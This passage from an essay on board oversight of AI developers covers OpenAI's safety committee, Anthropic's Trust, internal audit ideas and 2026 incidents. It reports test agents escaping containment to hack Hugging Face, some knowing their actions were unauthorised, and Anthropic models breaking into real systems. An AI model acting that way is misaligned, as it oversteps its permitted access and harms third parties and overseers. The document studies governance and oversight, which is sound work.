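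- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

The condition about shareholders' interests deals directly with the problem of losses larger than the company. An ordinary board could approve the hypothetical AI developer's project described earlier, because shareholders stood to gain far more than they risked. Directors bound by OpenAI's rule would have to ignore that gain and weigh the expected harm of $10 billion against any good the project would do for humanity. The rule came from two attorneys general, and few texts for directors have recommended anything as strict.

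Whoever decides whether an issue concerns safety also determines whether directors may consider shareholders' profits. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers who consider the company's restructuring a loss for the public. Suppose managers want to move a launch from June to April to beat a rival, which would shorten the testing. The directors may consider shareholders' profits if they treat this as a product decision, but not if they treat it as a safety decision.

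In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made the two requests, but his testimony is the best public evidence that directors of an AI developer have slowed a release.

It is less clear whether the committee can find out what it needs to know. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff working for them. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile campaign website. Transformer's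 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. But 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which introduces an interview with one of the plan's leading critics, says the final terms go "a fair way" towards protecting the mission.

The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. It received 26% of the company, a holding that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If a delayed release reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in a year. The directors are not allowed to consider that loss in a safety decision, but they would be aware of it. The Foundation is also entitled to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which preserves a small part of the old profit cap.

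The agreements require three committees of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations. This requirement is the clearest example of conventional management thinking in the agreements, and almost every large American company has similar committees. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that OpenAI has set up the required committees.

In 2026 OpenAI's boards gained two bank chief executives and an AI alignment researcher. On 22 July, a day after the company admitted that its models had hacked another firm, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported the appointment of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose forecasts of an AI takeover appear at the start of this history, to its own board and to the safety committee. The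 announcement credits him with taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so directors on both boards had a colleague who could explain misalignment from his own research.

### Anthropic's Trust and three founder-led companies

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members would have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its directors. Directors chosen by the Trust are now a majority of the board. Anthropic announced this when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, became a director.

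The trustees can replace directors but can't halt a model themselves. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects shareholders from trustees who act foolishly, but it weakens the Trust when Anthropic's mission conflicts with large financial interests, which is the situation Anthropic created it for.

Some people who advise ordinary boards also helped to design Anthropic's governance. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), a Yale law professor and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe the arrangement they had advised Anthropic on. Wilson Sonsini also surveyed company lawyers about their boards' readiness for AI. Advisers could evidently design governance for extreme risks when a client asked for it, which supports the view that guides for directors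 left out such risks because most readers did not need advice on them.

The trustees tend to come from public life and research. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Christiano was a trustee until 2024. The directors they have chosen are mostly experienced business people of the kind other boards recruit, such as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Narasimhan's experience may be particularly useful, because the head of a drug company will have seen expensive products fail safety trials.

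Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta, where he is chair and chief executive. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded and leads, also runs the business behind the chatbot Grok (Fortune, 2026). None of the three companies has a publicly known board committee that can halt a model on safety grounds. DeepMind came closest to having independent trustees during the failed negotiations that Mustafa Suleyman describes in *The Coming Wave*.

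Founder control could help in an emergency. Because Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, he could cancel a dangerous project that other shareholders wanted without fearing for his job. But if he wanted to continue and his directors objected, he could replace them.

### What safety researchers borrowed from management

Some researchers were studying corporate management during the years when management writers left out researchers' warnings about AI. One of them, Jonas Schuett, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the World Economic Forum put on its reading list for boards in 2020. His paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies a method that banks and many other companies already use.

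In the first line, the people who do the work, such as research and product teams, are responsible for its risks. In the second line, specialists in risk, law and security advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board. Schuett argues that the method could reveal risks that every team assumes another is handling, and could give directors a source of information besides senior managers.

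Suppose a research team at an AI developer sees agents exchanging messages without permission and decides this is harmless. A risk specialist who receives the team's log might connect it to another team's report of agents reaching the internet. If nobody acts on the connection, an auditor who samples old reports a month later can ask why, then tell the directors. These checks fail if the first team never records what it saw.

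In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that risks from advanced AI are hard to assess and that developers did not seem to follow good practice in managing them. Internal auditors could identify practices that do not work, correct directors' understanding of the risks, and receive complaints from staff. He admits that an internal audit function might not be enough but calls it an obvious first step.

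The three lines of defence model has a mixed record. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the system had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis, and partly blamed fashionable management theory. This finding fits Michael Power's critique of auditing. Auditors can confirm that a safety review took place without being able to tell whether it was any good. An AI developer would need auditors who understand its models, and most people who do probably already work for the teams that need checking.

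In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Schuett review ten techniques from other dangerous industries. Three are for identifying risks, five for analysing them, and two for judging whether they are acceptable. The ten include scenario analysis, which Power also recommends, and the risk matrix, which has the flaws Louis Anthony Cox described.

The bow tie, one of the more useful techniques for a developer, is a diagram with an accident at its centre, possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Barriers that should block each path are drawn across it. For example, the accident might be an AI agent leaving its test environment. If an agent has a 20% chance of trying in a given year, and each of two barriers fails one time in ten, the chance of an escape that year is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%, provided the barriers fail independently. If whatever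 defeats the first barrier also defeats the second, the chance is 2%. The assumption of independence is particularly doubtful when agents share what they have learned.

Developers or regulators have since adopted much of this in some form. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025, calls for companies to divide responsibility among those who own a risk, those who monitor it and those who assure the board that the process works. This division resembles the three lines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, gives a Safety Advisory Group of staff a role like the second line's. OpenAI published a narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with the European code and California's law, but according to Not For Private Gain, it does not give the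 group that role.

Internal audit of model safety has made less visible progress. None of the five companies has publicly described internal auditors who examine dangerous models and report directly to the board. OpenAI has instead begun to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Schuett's papers may have influenced some of these changes, but developers and regulators could easily have copied banks, which had used similar methods for decades.

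### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from when OpenAI first observed a problem to when it discovered the last model still running.

| Date | What happened |
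|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff respond to a more serious alert, make partial repairs and resume testing |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked |
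| 20–21 July | OpenAI realises that its own models were responsible, and discloses it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds the last active copy |

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the early July alert did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Schuett hoped the three lines would close this kind of gap. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others.

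Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the break-in. The company said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, but its long public account of the incident describes no role for the board or the committee before or after it. Under the new procedures, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test. These rules are sensible, and staff should not have to wait until they can reach part-time directors. Directors still need to hear about such alerts afterwards, particularly if the same kind recurs.

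The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented the break-in, because the main model involved was for internal research and OpenAI never planned to release it. The Delaware terms also let the committee review safety during model development and require safeguards, so it could have insisted on close monitoring of such tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system that would have caught the agents more than a day earlier was not running on these tests.

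Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that people at OpenAI chose the goals and the safeguards, that there is no evidence the agents were impossible to control, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. OpenAI's figures partly support them. In later tests, the safeguards on its public products could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. But some agents recognised that their actions were probably unauthorised and carried on, which is misalignment by any ordinary definition. A board can ask managers why they restarted the test and researchers why the model behaved as it did.

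Governance and safety writers disagreed about this incident much as they had about the crisis of 2023. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, suggested that companies may need to supervise test environments as closely as live systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI was treating the problem as mostly prosaic when it was not. Directors could adopt Governance Intelligence's suggestion at their next meeting, and it would have helped in July. If Mowshowitz is right, though, closer supervision of tests will work only until a more capable model finds a way around it.

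Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, and released its Astra model within days. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the safety committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably allowed this one. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by then, and the committee's reasons remain private.

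### Disclosures and departures

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The most awkward case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear of it until September, and Information Age reported that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. OpenAI has not said publicly when its directors found out. If they learned in June, they have to explain why the company did not tell the government for three months. Learning only in September would mean that the company's reporting system was too slow.

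In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four break-ins by its own models during tests. The models had been told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. This is compatible with the statement in its prospectus that the models were not pursuing goals beyond those tasks, because they were reckless in doing the tasks they were given. The assessment gives investors and directors a franker explanation than blaming a configuration error would, but Anthropic has not described what its board or the Trust did in response.

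Directors can also learn about danger from employees, if employees trust them enough to speak. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Either man may have never approached a director, or may have done so and persuaded no one, so their departures don't prove that the boards ignored them.

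*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, at least some of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company told Constantin that the team remains (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). An internal auditor who reported to the safety committee could have established the facts in both disputes without relying on the managers involved.

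The table lists what outsiders know of each board's part, and the record that would reveal more.

| Event | Public evidence of the board's part | What would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The safety committee was to oversee the investigation | The date of the committee's first report on it |
| OpenAI's other published cases, including Medicare | None | Reports to directors between June and September |
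| Anthropic's break-ins | A majority of directors signed a prospectus that described them | Board and Trust minutes from July to September |
| Coxon's resignation | None | Any warning he gave to directors or trustees |
| Robinson's resignation | None | Any warning he gave to the safety committee |

### A proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Few heads of large companies have offered to restrict their main product in this way.

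The pressure to keep up with rivals gives every developer a reason to continue, and removing it would take an agreement in which each developer could check the others, which one board can't achieve alone. OpenAI's Charter has long taken a different approach, promising that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and will help it instead. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to explain how it would keep that promise.

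Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards other kinds of training. If he is right, a board that enforced the limit could receive reassuring figures while the models became more dangerous.

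Altman is a director of OpenAI, but Brockman is not, and neither has said whether the rest of the board approved the proposal. The safety committee could already set its own limit on OpenAI's releases, because it can halt a model without rivals' consent.
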